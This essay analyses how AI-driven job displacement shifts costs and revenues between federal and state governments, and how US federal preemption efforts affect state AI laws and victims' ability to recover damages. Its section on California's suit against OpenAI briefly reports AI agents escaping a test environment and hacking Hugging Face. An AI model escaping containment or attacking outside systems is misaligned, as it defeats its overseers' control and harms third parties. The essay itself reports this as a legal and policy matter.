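The US federal government pays more of the costs than the argument suggests, since most of the tax lost with a salary is federal. In 2023 it collected roughly 65% of all US tax, counting social security. Suppose it would collect the same share of any extra tax revenue from AI, lose the same share of the tax on vanished wages, and pay 10% of unemployment benefits. If lost tax makes up 60% of the total cost and benefits make up 40%, the federal government pays 43% of the total, and the ratio of its share of the gains to its share of the costs is about 1.5. If lost tax makes up 90% of the cost, the ratio falls to about 1.1, and the mismatch hardly matters. Which case is closer to the truth depends on which budgets lose money when machines replace workers.

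In Canada and Germany, national insurance pays the first benefits, which brings the ratio closer to 1. In the EU, the central institutions pay almost none of the costs and receive 1% of tax revenue or less. The ratio of two numbers so close to zero could be almost anything, so we can't tell from budgets whether the EU institutions will push too fast. Those institutions would gain mostly politically from faster adoption, such as by getting credit for economic growth.

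The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade association, estimates in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that federal preemption of state AI laws would save the US federal government about $600 billion through 2035. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, published the estimate while Congress was considering such a measure, and urged Congress to adopt it.

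Cheaper procurement accounts for $39 billion of the total. Federal agencies spend about $126 billion a year on consultants, accountants and other professional services, or roughly $1.3 trillion over a decade. Wagener assumes that uniform rules would raise AI use at those firms by 20% and that AI makes a worker 15% more productive. These assumptions imply a 3% saving, which Wagener expects the firms to pass on to the government because they bid competitively.

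The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts from a forecast by Penn Wharton, a group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. That adds about $3.2 trillion in output over the decade. Wagener multiplies this by 17.3%, the usual ratio of federal receipts to GDP.

Penn Wharton forecast how much AI would add to GDP, but Wagener credits the whole gain to preemption. This in effect assumes that AI would add nothing to GDP for ten years if state laws stayed in place. The procurement calculation assumes only that preemption would raise adoption by 20%. If the gain in GDP rose in proportion to adoption, preemption would account for a sixth of it, or about $94 billion in tax, and the total saving would be about $130 billion. Wagener calls the estimate conservative because Penn Wharton's forecast is the lowest of the four considered. Using the lowest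 forecast guards against overstating what AI adds to GDP, but not against overstating preemption's share of it.

Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), also by Wagener, had put the saving lower, at up to $269 billion. Between the two versions, the procurement saving fell from $65 billion to $39 billion and the extra tax rose from $204 billion to $561 billion, mainly because Wagener calculated GDP growth differently.

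Neither version counts any cost to the states, including unemployment benefits, the states' share of Medicaid, and the losses of people who could no longer sue under a state law. Both also omit the states' gains. Given how US tax revenue was divided in 2023, the method behind the $561 billion would also give state and local governments about $300 billion, with the same overstatement. For federal revenue, Wagener assumes that income from AI yields as much tax as other income, which would be too optimistic if AI shifted income from wages to more lightly taxed profits.

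In the example's terms, CCIA sets the central government's share of the costs at zero, so the ratio is infinite and no speed is too high. A government that relied on such estimates would push adoption too fast, in line with the argument. But this estimate comes from an industry group, so it isn't evidence that the federal government thinks this way.

### Does the central government ignore costs outside its budget?

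Economists have studied a closely related problem in taxation since the 1980s. When two levels of government tax the same thing, a tax rise by one shrinks what the other can tax. *Vertical Tax Externalities in the Theory of Fiscal Federalism* (Keen, 1998) shows that if both governments ignore this effect, and nothing else distorts their choices, both set taxes too high.

Let q be the price of a good including tax, t the state tax on it and T the federal tax. Let e be the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Raising one more dollar appears to the state to cost its residents 1/(1 − et/q) dollars. The true cost is 1/(1 − e(t + T)/q), because federal revenue falls too. For a good that sells for $10, with a state tax of $1, a federal tax of $2 and e equal to 0.5, the state puts the cost at $1.05, but the true cost is $1.18. The federal government likewise overlooks the fall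 in state revenue and puts the cost at $1.11.

Federal and state or provincial tax bases overlap heavily in North America. By Keen's rough estimate for 1992, taxes that both levels of government could set brought in 97% of US federal revenue and 44% of state revenue, excluding social security. In Canada, they brought in 96% of federal revenue and 70% of provincial revenue.

When one level of government promotes AI, it changes the other level's budget, as a tax rise does. The change can be a gain as well as a loss. Keen gives the example of states that tax cigarettes and spend the money on highways, while the federal government taxes petrol. Better highways lead people to drive more, so federal revenue rises. Similarly, if AI raises state tax revenue by more than it adds to state costs, a federal government that ignores state budgets will promote AI too little.

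Early work on these effects mostly found costs passing from states to the federal government. William Johnson was the first to point this out, in 1988, according to Boadway, Marchand and Vigneault in *The Consequences of Overlapping Tax Bases for Redistribution and Public Spending*. When a state raises income tax to help the poor, people report less income, federal revenue falls, and taxpayers in other states cover part of the loss.

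Johnson had measured the effect in an earlier working paper, *Marginal Costs of Income Redistribution at the State Level* (1986), which used US household data to compare what redistribution costs taxpayers when a state does it and when the federal government does. Under moderate assumptions about how taxes affect working hours, the state's cost was lower unless a 1% change in income caused more than 0.5% of residents to move. Estimates for welfare recipients ranged from 0.11% to 1.7%. The effect therefore offset some of the migration cost that Musgrave feared would make state welfare too expensive. Boadway and Keen, in *Efficiency and the optimal direction of federal-state transfers*, went further and argued that efficiency might even require states to transfer money to the federal government.

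This work shows that lower governments also escape costs. When a state subsidises AI and loses well-paid jobs, the federal treasury bears most of the lost income tax.

Johnson also gave a reason to doubt that the federal government escapes costs in the same way. A federal policy that reduces incomes also reduces state revenue, and citizens can't avoid that loss by moving to another state. Everyone who bears the loss is a federal citizen, so a federal government that cares about its citizens' welfare will count it. Agrawal and colleagues describe later models in which the federal government considers state revenue, while each state considers only the federal losses that affect its own residents. Keen finds that a federal government can achieve the same result as a single national government if it anticipates how states will respond and can move money freely between levels of government.

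The tax models assume, rather than show, that a central government ignores the states. Whether that assumption holds for AI depends largely on whether voters can trace a cost to its source. A resident whose state cuts services to pay for unemployment benefits will probably blame the governor rather than a federal tax deduction passed three years earlier.

The argument is strong only if the central government gives very little weight to other budgets. In the example, if it values each dollar outside its own budget at 50 cents, it acts as if it had 80% of the gains and 65% of the costs. It then chooses a speed of 1.23, and the country's net gain is 47 out of a possible 50. If it values an outside dollar at 25 cents, the speed is 1.47 and the net gain is 39.

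There is little direct evidence on how much weight a federal government gives to the states' losses. Agrawal and colleagues report conflicting results from tests of how lower governments react to federal taxes. US states raised their excise taxes when the federal government raised its own, while a Canadian study found the opposite. Each country has only one federal government, which makes its influence hard to separate from everything else that happened at the time. The argument about AI also depends on how the federal government responds to losses in the states, which these tests don't measure.

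### Whether costs rise faster than speed

If costs rose only in proportion to speed, the two levels could agree. Suppose the country pays 50a instead of 50a², and the shares stay the same. For each unit of speed, the central government then gains 60 and pays 15, while lower governments gain 40 and pay 35. Both want the highest speed available, which is also best for the country as a whole.

Costs are likely to rise faster than that. When an insurer cuts jobs slowly, some handlers retire and others move into vacancies. But when every insurer in a state cuts jobs in the same year, the handlers compete for the same vacancies and training places, so more of them stay unemployed long enough to need welfare. How steeply the cost rises is hard to know before the layoffs happen.

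The division of costs can also change with speed, since the US federal government usually takes on a larger share when unemployment jumps. Suppose the central government in the example pays 30% of the costs up to a speed of 1.5 and 60% of any further cost. It would stop at 1.5, because each additional unit of speed would cost it at least 90 and bring in only 60. The country's net gain would be 37.5, better than zero but well short of 50. The prospect of paying for a crisis therefore discourages the most reckless speeds, but it does not restrain a central government whose policies displace people gradually.

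## What automation has done to public budgets at each level

Between 1990 and the late 2010s, companies in rich countries installed large numbers of industrial robots, and China became a major exporter of manufactured goods. Both changes eliminated factory jobs. Economists have since traced the effects on local job markets, tax revenue and benefit payments, so we can check whether lower levels of government bear the costs. Trade with China is a useful comparison to automation because it displaced similar workers, and the benefits they drew are recorded in more detail.

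### Robots and local jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared US commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a job market, from 1990 onwards. They calculated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries before the robots arrived and the rate at which European firms, which were ahead in robotics, adopted robots in those industries. If 10% of a zone's workers make cars and European carmakers add 20 robots per 1,000 workers, the car industry adds 2 robots per 1,000 workers to the zone's exposure. They used this measure rather than a count of each zone's robots because a zone may buy robots for reasons that also affect its jobs, such as a booming factory.

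One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of a zone's people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, relative to a zone with no exposure to robots. About six jobs were lost per robot. Some of those jobs were in shops, construction and personal services, which lost customers when factory workers lost pay.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate a national loss of only 3.3 jobs per robot, because cheaper goods and higher profits benefit people in other zones. This estimate depends on a model of trade between zones, so it is less certain than the local one. If it is roughly right, gains elsewhere offset nearly half of the local loss. The state with the car plants bears the full loss but receives only a small part of those gains.

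In later US data, however, *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, El Cheikh Taha and colleagues, 2026) found no fall in employment in exposed zones between 2004 and 2016. Robots still reduced employment early in that period, but the effect later turned positive. The same paper reports that Dauth and colleagues (2021) found no net loss of local jobs from robots in Germany, because business services added about as many jobs as manufacturing lost. A worker who moves from a car plant to a nearby service firm costs the public little, unless the new job pays much less.

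Studies of French and Spanish firms found that companies with robots grew at their competitors' expense, so automation in one state can cause layoffs in another.

### Lower revenue and less money for schools

*Industrial automation and local public goods* (Spreen, Wang and Yang, 2025) found that US state and local governments more exposed to automation collected less revenue per resident and spent less. The cuts fell mainly on schools, largely because states gave them less support, and pupils' test scores declined.

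This cost is different from the unemployment benefits in the insurer example. State and local governments have to keep their operating budgets close to balance, so they cannot borrow to cover a long fall in revenue. They have to raise tax rates or cut services, and schools are among their most expensive services. By cutting school support, the states also passed part of their loss to school districts.

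The comparison is between places more and less exposed to automation, so it does not show that state and local revenue fell nationwide. Less exposed places may have gained from cheaper goods and higher profits. Federal revenue may have fallen too, because the federal government taxes the same wages as the states.

### Who paid for benefits after the China shock

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, measured how import competition from China affected benefit payments in 722 US commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. They measured each zone's exposure by the growth in Chinese imports per worker, given its industries. An increase of $1,000 per worker lowered the share of working-age people in work by 0.77 percentage points. Only about a quarter of that fall was higher unemployment, and the rest was people who were no longer looking for work and so could not claim unemployment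 benefits.

The same $1,000 increase raised annual public payments by about $58 per resident:

| Type of payment | Rise per resident | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | $18.27 | Medicare federal, Medicaid shared |
| Social Security retirement benefits | $10.00 | Federal government |
| Social Security disability benefits | $8.40 | Federal government |
| Income support and food aid | $7.20 | Mostly federal government |
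| Education and training aid | $3.71 | Mostly federal government |
| Unemployment benefits | $3.42 | Mostly states |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 | Federal government |
| Other payments | $6.50 | Unclear |
| Total | $57.73 | |

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. If all the extra medical spending was on Medicare and all the income support was federal, the states paid only for unemployment benefits, or 7% of the $51.23 that can be assigned to a programme. If all the extra medical spending was on Medicaid, and the states paid half of that and half of the income support, their share was 32%. The second case is deliberately extreme, since the income support included food aid, which was almost entirely federal. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), a follow-up with data to 2019, found that the extra payments were mainly Social Security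 and Medicare, which points towards the lower figure.

The estimates for medical and unemployment benefits are imprecise, and either effect could be zero. The follow-up does support a temporary rise in unemployment benefits, with no clear effect after 2013. State unemployment funds therefore paid for a much shorter time than federal programmes did. About one in ten people who lost work because of the imports ended up on federal disability insurance. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers displaced by imports, contributed only 23 cents.

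Wages fell by $549 a year per working-age adult, far more than benefits rose. If each lost dollar of wages costs the federal government 15 cents in tax and state and local governments 8 cents, which is close to the actual division of US tax revenue, the federal government loses $82 per working-age adult and state and local governments lose $44. The state and local tax loss is roughly nine times the extra unemployment benefits, which come to only about $5 per working-age adult. This fits the finding that automation hurt schools.

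The US federal government bears between 66% and 76% of the combined cost of lost tax revenue and benefit payments. In the earlier tax-share model, it received 65% of the extra revenue from AI. If AI displaced workers the way earlier automation did, the federal share of the costs would be at least as large as its share of the gains, so the federal budget would give Washington no reason to push adoption too fast.

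The calculation leaves out the cost of worse schooling and treats all states as one. A state with many displaced workers loses much more than its share of the national gains. The US evidence is therefore stronger for a mismatch between the federal government and hard-hit states than for one between the federal government and the states as a whole.

### Robots and disability insurance

Robots, unlike imports, seem to have reduced the cost of federal disability insurance. Altindag and colleagues estimate that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered applications by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents between 2004 and 2016. Applications fell most among people aged 55 to 64, whose employment rose. Robots may have taken over heavy or dangerous tasks, or people with health problems may have had less reason to apply because they could still find work.

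The effect amounts to about 35,000 fewer applications a year. Altindag and colleagues value these at $3.4 billion in expected disability and Medicare payments, or roughly $97,000 per application. The total is the present value of payments over many years, so the government does not save $3.4 billion in cash each year.

The car industry installed 81% of new US robots in this period and accounts for most of the variation behind the estimate. The result holds up under several checks for other changes in car manufacturing, but it applies more to that industry than to automation in general. It still makes a mismatch between levels of government more likely for robots than for imports, because state and local governments lost revenue in places with many robots while a large federal programme probably saved money.

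### Tax revenue in Europe

In the EU, member states collect almost all tax, so they bear almost all of any fall in revenue. In *Automation and taxation*, Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2024) studied 19 European countries, including the United Kingdom, from 1995 to 2016. Before 2008, greater use of robots was associated with lower total tax revenue, particularly from taxes on capital. The link later faded, which they attribute to new jobs and a shift in output towards services.

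Income from both labour and capital fell at first in this case. The fall in capital taxes is surprising because a common worry is that automation turns highly taxed wages into lightly taxed profits. Taxes on labour made up only about 32% of revenue in these countries, so a study of wages alone would have missed much of the change.

Computers and communications equipment had a weaker but more lasting effect than robots. They were associated with slightly lower total revenue and lower taxes on goods throughout the period, while capital income rose. These results may be a better guide to the effects of AI because computers, unlike industrial robots, also do office work. But the data cover only 19 countries, so it is hard to separate the effect of computers from other changes in the same years.

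### What AI could do to each level's taxes

Agrawal and Fox (2026), in *The Smarter State?*, expect AI to affect state and local budgets largely through channels familiar from e-commerce and remote work. AI shifts income from labour towards capital, and the tax base towards consumption and market activity. A state can gain or lose from this, depending on what it taxes.

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example replaces $6 million of salaries with a $2 million AI subscription. A state with a 5% income tax loses about $300,000 a year. If its 6% sales tax covers digital services, it gets $120,000 back. It may also collect tax on the insurer's higher profits, although some of those profits will be taxable in other states.

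*Public Finance in the Age of AI* argues that consumption taxes may become the main source of revenue if AI displaces human labour. That shift could favour the states, because the federal government has no general sales tax. The paper also describes a later stage in which AI systems produce most economic value and use a growing share of resources. Human consumption would then shrink as a tax base too.

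Business taxes may not replace the lost income tax. RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* concludes that they would not. If a few companies own the AI, most of the lost wages become profits, but the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double to match the rate on labour. If AI is cheap and widely available, competition may remove much of the profit too. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, rejects the premise that labour income will fall and advises governments not to change the tax base on that assumption.

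AI can also make governments cheaper to run, for example by helping them enforce tax law. Agrawal and Fox stress that how much this saves depends on labour-intensive services such as schools. They also expect larger governments to benefit more because they have more data. A small state with heavy job losses could therefore lose revenue without saving much on administration, unless it shares data and systems with other states.

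States vary in how well they prepare for such changes. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a US research and policy organisation, found 418 state practices for studying long-term changes in population, climate or technology. Only about a third include analysis of the effect on budgets. Pew judged that just six states regularly assess such risks and use the results when they write their budgets. Legislators in New Mexico, one of the six, discussed the tax effects of AI in 2024.

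### Federal debt can fall while workers lose out

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates how several AI scenarios would affect US federal debt over 30 years if policy stayed the same. It starts from Congressional Budget Office projections that debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175%.

The first scenario adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the private sector, and everyone's income rises in proportion. GDP ends up 16% higher than in the projection, and debt as a share of GDP ends up 39 percentage points lower. Only 2 of those points come from higher revenue relative to GDP, while 30 come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices instead of wages.

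In the second scenario, all the extra income goes to the richest fifth of the population. Debt falls by 49 points, more than in the first scenario, because people with high incomes pay higher tax rates.

The third scenario adds job losses to the same growth and inequality. Unemployment rises by 1 percentage point and the share of people in the labour force falls by 1 point, affecting about 3 million people at any time. Debt still falls by about 49 points, so the job losses leave the federal outlook roughly unchanged.

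That result follows largely from Dynan and colleagues' assumption that the remaining workers make up for the lost work, through longer hours or better skills, so neither GDP nor labour's share of income changes. They also leave out the extra spending to support people without work. If the lost work reduced GDP, debt would fall by less. In a harsher fourth scenario, they drop the assumption about labour's share and assume that all the gains go to owners of capital and 6% fewer people work.

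The scenarios cover only the federal budget, but a rough calculation gives part of the cost to the states. One percent of a labour force of 170 million is 1.7 million people. If a third of them draw benefits at any given time, at the 2025 average of $464 a week, the states pay about $14 billion more a year. A larger economy would also bring them more tax revenue, which could easily exceed that sum. But the revenue would go mostly to states with many high earners, while states with many layoffs would pay most of the benefits.

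Some of the federal improvement might also come at the states' expense. In the first scenario, federal spending that Congress sets each year falls from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056. That category includes money for schools and transport, which states would have to replace or do without. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let this spending shrink so far, because the spending has usually kept pace with the economy. Part of the improvement may therefore never appear.

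### From factory jobs to office jobs

*How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) compares occupations and finds that as pay and required education rise, exposure to robots falls and exposure to AI language models increases. A well-paid office worker pays more federal income tax than a factory worker, and states cap unemployment benefits however much a worker earned. For each dollar of lost wages, AI should therefore cost the federal government more in tax revenue than robots did, and cost state unemployment funds less.

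AI probably won't produce the savings on disability insurance that robots did. Robots can take over heavy lifting that wears out older workers, but an AI system that reads insurance claims doesn't relieve anyone of physical strain. If displaced office workers in poor health apply for disability benefits, as people did after the China shock, federal costs would rise.

The scenarios by Dynan and colleagues assume that AI displaces people in one occupation after another across the country, whereas Chinese imports hit particular factory regions. If so, one state's revenue, services and jobs would be less likely to all decline together, as they did in some factory towns. The damage would also be harder to measure, because studies of robots and imports compare heavily and lightly exposed places and so miss any effect that reaches all places equally.

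Office workers may find new jobs more easily. A 2026 study by Manning and Aguirre, cited by Dynan and colleagues, found that people in occupations more exposed to AI tend to be better able to change jobs. Millions of exposed workers, many in clerical and administrative roles, would still struggle. Telephone operators are a useful precedent because they did service work. A decade after mechanical switches replaced them, they tended to have lower-paid jobs or to have stopped working.

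A recovery in local employment doesn't necessarily help such people. Autor and co-authors, cited by Dynan and colleagues, found that places hit by Chinese imports generally regained their lost jobs, but almost entirely because new people entered the local job market. Local tax revenue can therefore recover while displaced workers still need support.

Employers' announcements of AI layoffs are a poor basis for estimating any of these costs. The cost to each level of government depends mostly on how many of the people laid off find work quickly, retire or later need public support, which even an accurate count of layoffs would not measure.

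## United States: federal limits on state AI law and who answers for harm

Studies of robots and imports measure taxes and benefit payments, so they leave out uncompensated harm to victims. In the United States, state law mostly decides whether victims are compensated. A patient hurt by a faulty diagnostic system sues under state tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful injury. A homeowner relies on state contract and insurance law if an insurer's system wrongly rejects a storm claim. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, also sue companies under state laws against deceptive or harmful business practices.

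The United States has no general federal tort law, so someone whose state claim is preempted may have no other claim unless Congress creates one.

### How federal law displaces state law

Courts distinguish express, conflict and field preemption. Express preemption applies when a federal law says which state laws it displaces. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a 1978 law that bars states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". Conflict preemption applies when nobody can obey both the state and federal laws, or when the state law defeats the purpose of the federal one. Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that courts conclude Congress left the states no room to regulate it. Nuclear safety is the usual example.

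The Supreme Court has held that federal law blocks some state injury claims but not others. In 1976 Congress expressly barred states from adding their own safety requirements for medical devices. The Court held in Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) that this also barred a damages claim over a catheter that burst during heart treatment, because the duties that courts enforce in injury cases count as state requirements. Federal law gave the patient no alternative claim. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), an injured driver argued that Honda should have fitted an airbag. She lost because a federal rule deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other devices. But in Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee (1984), the Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar punitive damages for plutonium contamination.

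A federal law that seems to cover only how companies design products can therefore also block injury claims. Congress can guard against this with a savings clause, which preserves certain state laws or claims, but the driver in Geier lost even though the federal law in that case had one.

The president cannot displace state AI law alone. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials, as Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*. It can tell them to go to court, attach conditions to grants, or start work on a regulation. An agency's regulation can displace state law, but generally only if Congress gave the agency authority over the subject.

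Since 2025, Congress and the administration have used or proposed four main instruments against state AI laws:

| Instrument | Injury claims | Enforcement by states | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 2025 | Would have blocked liability rules written for AI | Would have stopped it for most AI laws | Removed by the Senate |
| Executive Order 14365 | Not mentioned | Discouraged through lawsuits and grant conditions | In effect |
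| Suit against Colorado | Not directly affected | Suspended for Colorado's AI law | No ruling on the merits |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft | Depends on wording | Would stop it for laws on AI development | Not enacted |

### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting federal rules in their place. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has typically set federal rules when it displaced state laws. They add that, under a Supreme Court ruling, Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate in a field, but must itself regulate private companies or people there.

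The Senate turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband funds. According to Bullock, under the final drafts only states that accepted a share of $500 million in new broadband funds would have risked their existing broadband grants. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The House text exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, so an ordinary negligence claim would probably have survived. But general negligence law usually makes victims prove what went wrong inside a system that only the vendor can inspect. States could not have enforced liability rules written specifically for AI, including any that shifted this burden to the vendor. Under the moratorium, people who were harmed but couldn't prove fault would have kept bearing the loss themselves.

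### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed the order printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order suggests arguing that such laws burden interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. It does not mention tort claims or compensation.

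Bullock expected both arguments to fail against the best-known state laws. In a 2023 case about pork, the Supreme Court held that a state law generally doesn't violate the Constitution's commerce clause unless it deliberately favours in-state businesses, and the main AI laws don't. Under an older test, from a 1970 case about cantaloupes, a court can strike down a law if its burden on commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, but that would mean overruling a legislature's judgment about safety, which courts rarely do. There were also few federal regulations on AI for a state law to conflict with.

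The order's financial threat may be more effective. The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026 to list "onerous" state AI laws. States with listed laws would lose their remaining federal broadband money for purposes other than building networks. Bullock puts that money at more than $21 billion, an average of about $375 million for each of the 56 states and territories in the programme. Other federal agencies had to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants, which total more than $250 billion a year. A state that already had such a law could keep a grant by agreeing not to enforce the law during the grant period.

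Such an agreement binds state officials, but residents could presumably still sue under any state law that allows private claims. The threat therefore mainly discourages attorneys general from enforcing AI laws and legislatures from passing new ones. Ko and Stroud report that a Utah bill imposing safety and transparency duties on AI developers won unanimous support in committee but failed after federal officials and industry opposed it.

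It is uncertain whether the administration can lawfully withhold the money. Congress set the formula for dividing the broadband funds and did not mention AI laws. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island struck down similar conditions that tied transport grants to immigration enforcement. Claims under the broadband statute are harder to win, however, because they require corruption, fraud or other misconduct by officials. Bullock thinks the prospect of waiting years for the money could be enough to discourage some states.

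Poorer rural states depend on these grants more than California or New York do. If the threat works, it will therefore work best in the states that can least afford to support residents harmed by AI.

The order also directed two agencies to develop theories of preemption. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace state ones, although it regulates telecommunications and has never had authority over AI. The Federal Trade Commission was to issue a policy statement explaining when a state law that requires changes to a model's "truthful outputs" forces companies to deceive customers, though such a statement generally can't displace state law on its own. The disclosure standard would not directly affect tort claims, but a weak one could deprive victims of evidence, since safety documents that a state requires a developer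 to publish can help show that the developer was careless.

In its March 2026 framework for legislation, the White House dropped the explicit funding threats and promised to respect state powers over consumer protection, fraud and child safety. Ko and Stroud point out that the framework left the order itself unchanged. It is unclear whether any state has lost broadband money because of an AI law. The privacy group EPIC has opposed each federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

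### The suit against Colorado

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered systems used to make important decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance. It required developers and businesses using them to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. According to the Clearinghouse's case file, *xAI v. Weiser*, the company argued that the law violated free speech, equal protection and other constitutional guarantees.

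The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the administration's first court action against state AI regulation. The department argued that the law itself discriminated, because it pushed companies to adjust their systems by race and sex and exempted efforts to increase diversity. It did not rely on preemption.

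Colorado agreed to suspend enforcement of its AI act. On May 14 it repealed the act and replaced it with one that takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). Federal pressure may have hastened the change but probably didn't cause it, since the governor who signed the original act had criticised it from early on and legislators had already postponed it once.

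The suspension continues under the new act because the court's April 27 order also covers any replacement passed in the same session. The order bars the attorney general from acting on violations committed up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI need not file that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts detailed rules, and the attorney general scheduled a hearing on those rules for October 26, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The docket showed no request by mid-November. As the order is worded, the attorney general may never be able to act against a company that breaks the new act in January 2027, even after the suspension ends. The wording isn't limited to xAI, although Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the suspension as protecting that company.

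The 2024 act left enforcement entirely to the attorney general, so suspending it did not take away any individual's right to sue. A rejected job applicant can still sue the employer under federal and state discrimination law. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that it is harder to sue the firm that supplied the software. The act would have let the state pursue that firm. If xAI and the Justice Department win, employers and landlords will pay for more of the harm caused by biased software, and applicants who can't prove discrimination will have to absorb their own losses.

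The federal side has had less success in Minnesota, which banned AI tools that make realistic nude images of people and set penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July 2026, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A judge refused to block the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The judge's reasons, as summarised in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, leave the free speech question largely open. xAI has appealed.

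### The June 2026 draft and the new Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill. It would displace state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, it contains federal rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face an audit every six months, as Tech Times reports in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

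A federal limit on state laws about AI development would leave in place most state rules for employers, insurers and other users of AI. One such rule, in effect in Connecticut since October 2026, requires employers to disclose in mass layoff notices whether AI was involved. Mills describes Connecticut as one of the first states to require this. These notices could give states some of the information they lack about workers displaced by AI.

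Injury claims against developers are at greater risk. A claim that a company tested its model carelessly concerns development, and after Riegel a court could treat the duty behind that claim as a state law that the bill displaces. Unless clear wording prevents this, a person harmed by a badly built model might have no claim against its maker for as long as the preemption lasts. Audits may prevent some harm, but they don't compensate people who are injured.

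House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release. After the November midterm elections, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, when any bills not yet passed will lapse. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but think the vote could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. President Trump can still veto a bill he considers too strict. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that major preemption laws have usually been bipartisan and have passed when industry feared a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one. A deal in 2027 would probably need stronger federal duties than the June draft.

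### California's suit against OpenAI

While Congress debated, states used existing laws. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court over an incident in July, when the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

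Bonta relies on two general legal ideas, public nuisance and deception, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably endangers the public. The deception claim alleges that OpenAI promised more safety than it delivered. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI responds that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

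Neither remedy is designed to repay Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim. The suit helps victims mainly through deterrence, since a company that may lose its profits has a reason to take more care. At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, including dangerous medical advice. Florida, whose attorney general is a Republican, announced its case as the *First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

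The California case also shows how hard it is to separate rules for developers from liability for harm. Nuisance law applies to every business, so the House version of the moratorium would probably have left it in force. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. If a federal law displaced state rules on AI development, OpenAI could argue that a court order to change its practices was such a rule.

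### The case for preemption and the case against it

Supporters of preemption argue that a developer sells the same model in every state and so has to satisfy every state's rules at once. According to the executive order, start-ups suffer most from these "50 different regulatory regimes." Congress has accepted this argument before, for aircraft, food labels and vehicle emissions.

Fu and Phillips-Robins reply that different laws do not necessarily conflict. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws on AI, but most were narrow. For example, 22 states banned AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. Only Colorado imposed broad duties on developers. States have passed more laws since then, so the complaint may be stronger now. It is strongest for the development of large models and weakest for uses such as hiring and insurance, where firms already deal with different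 rules in each state.

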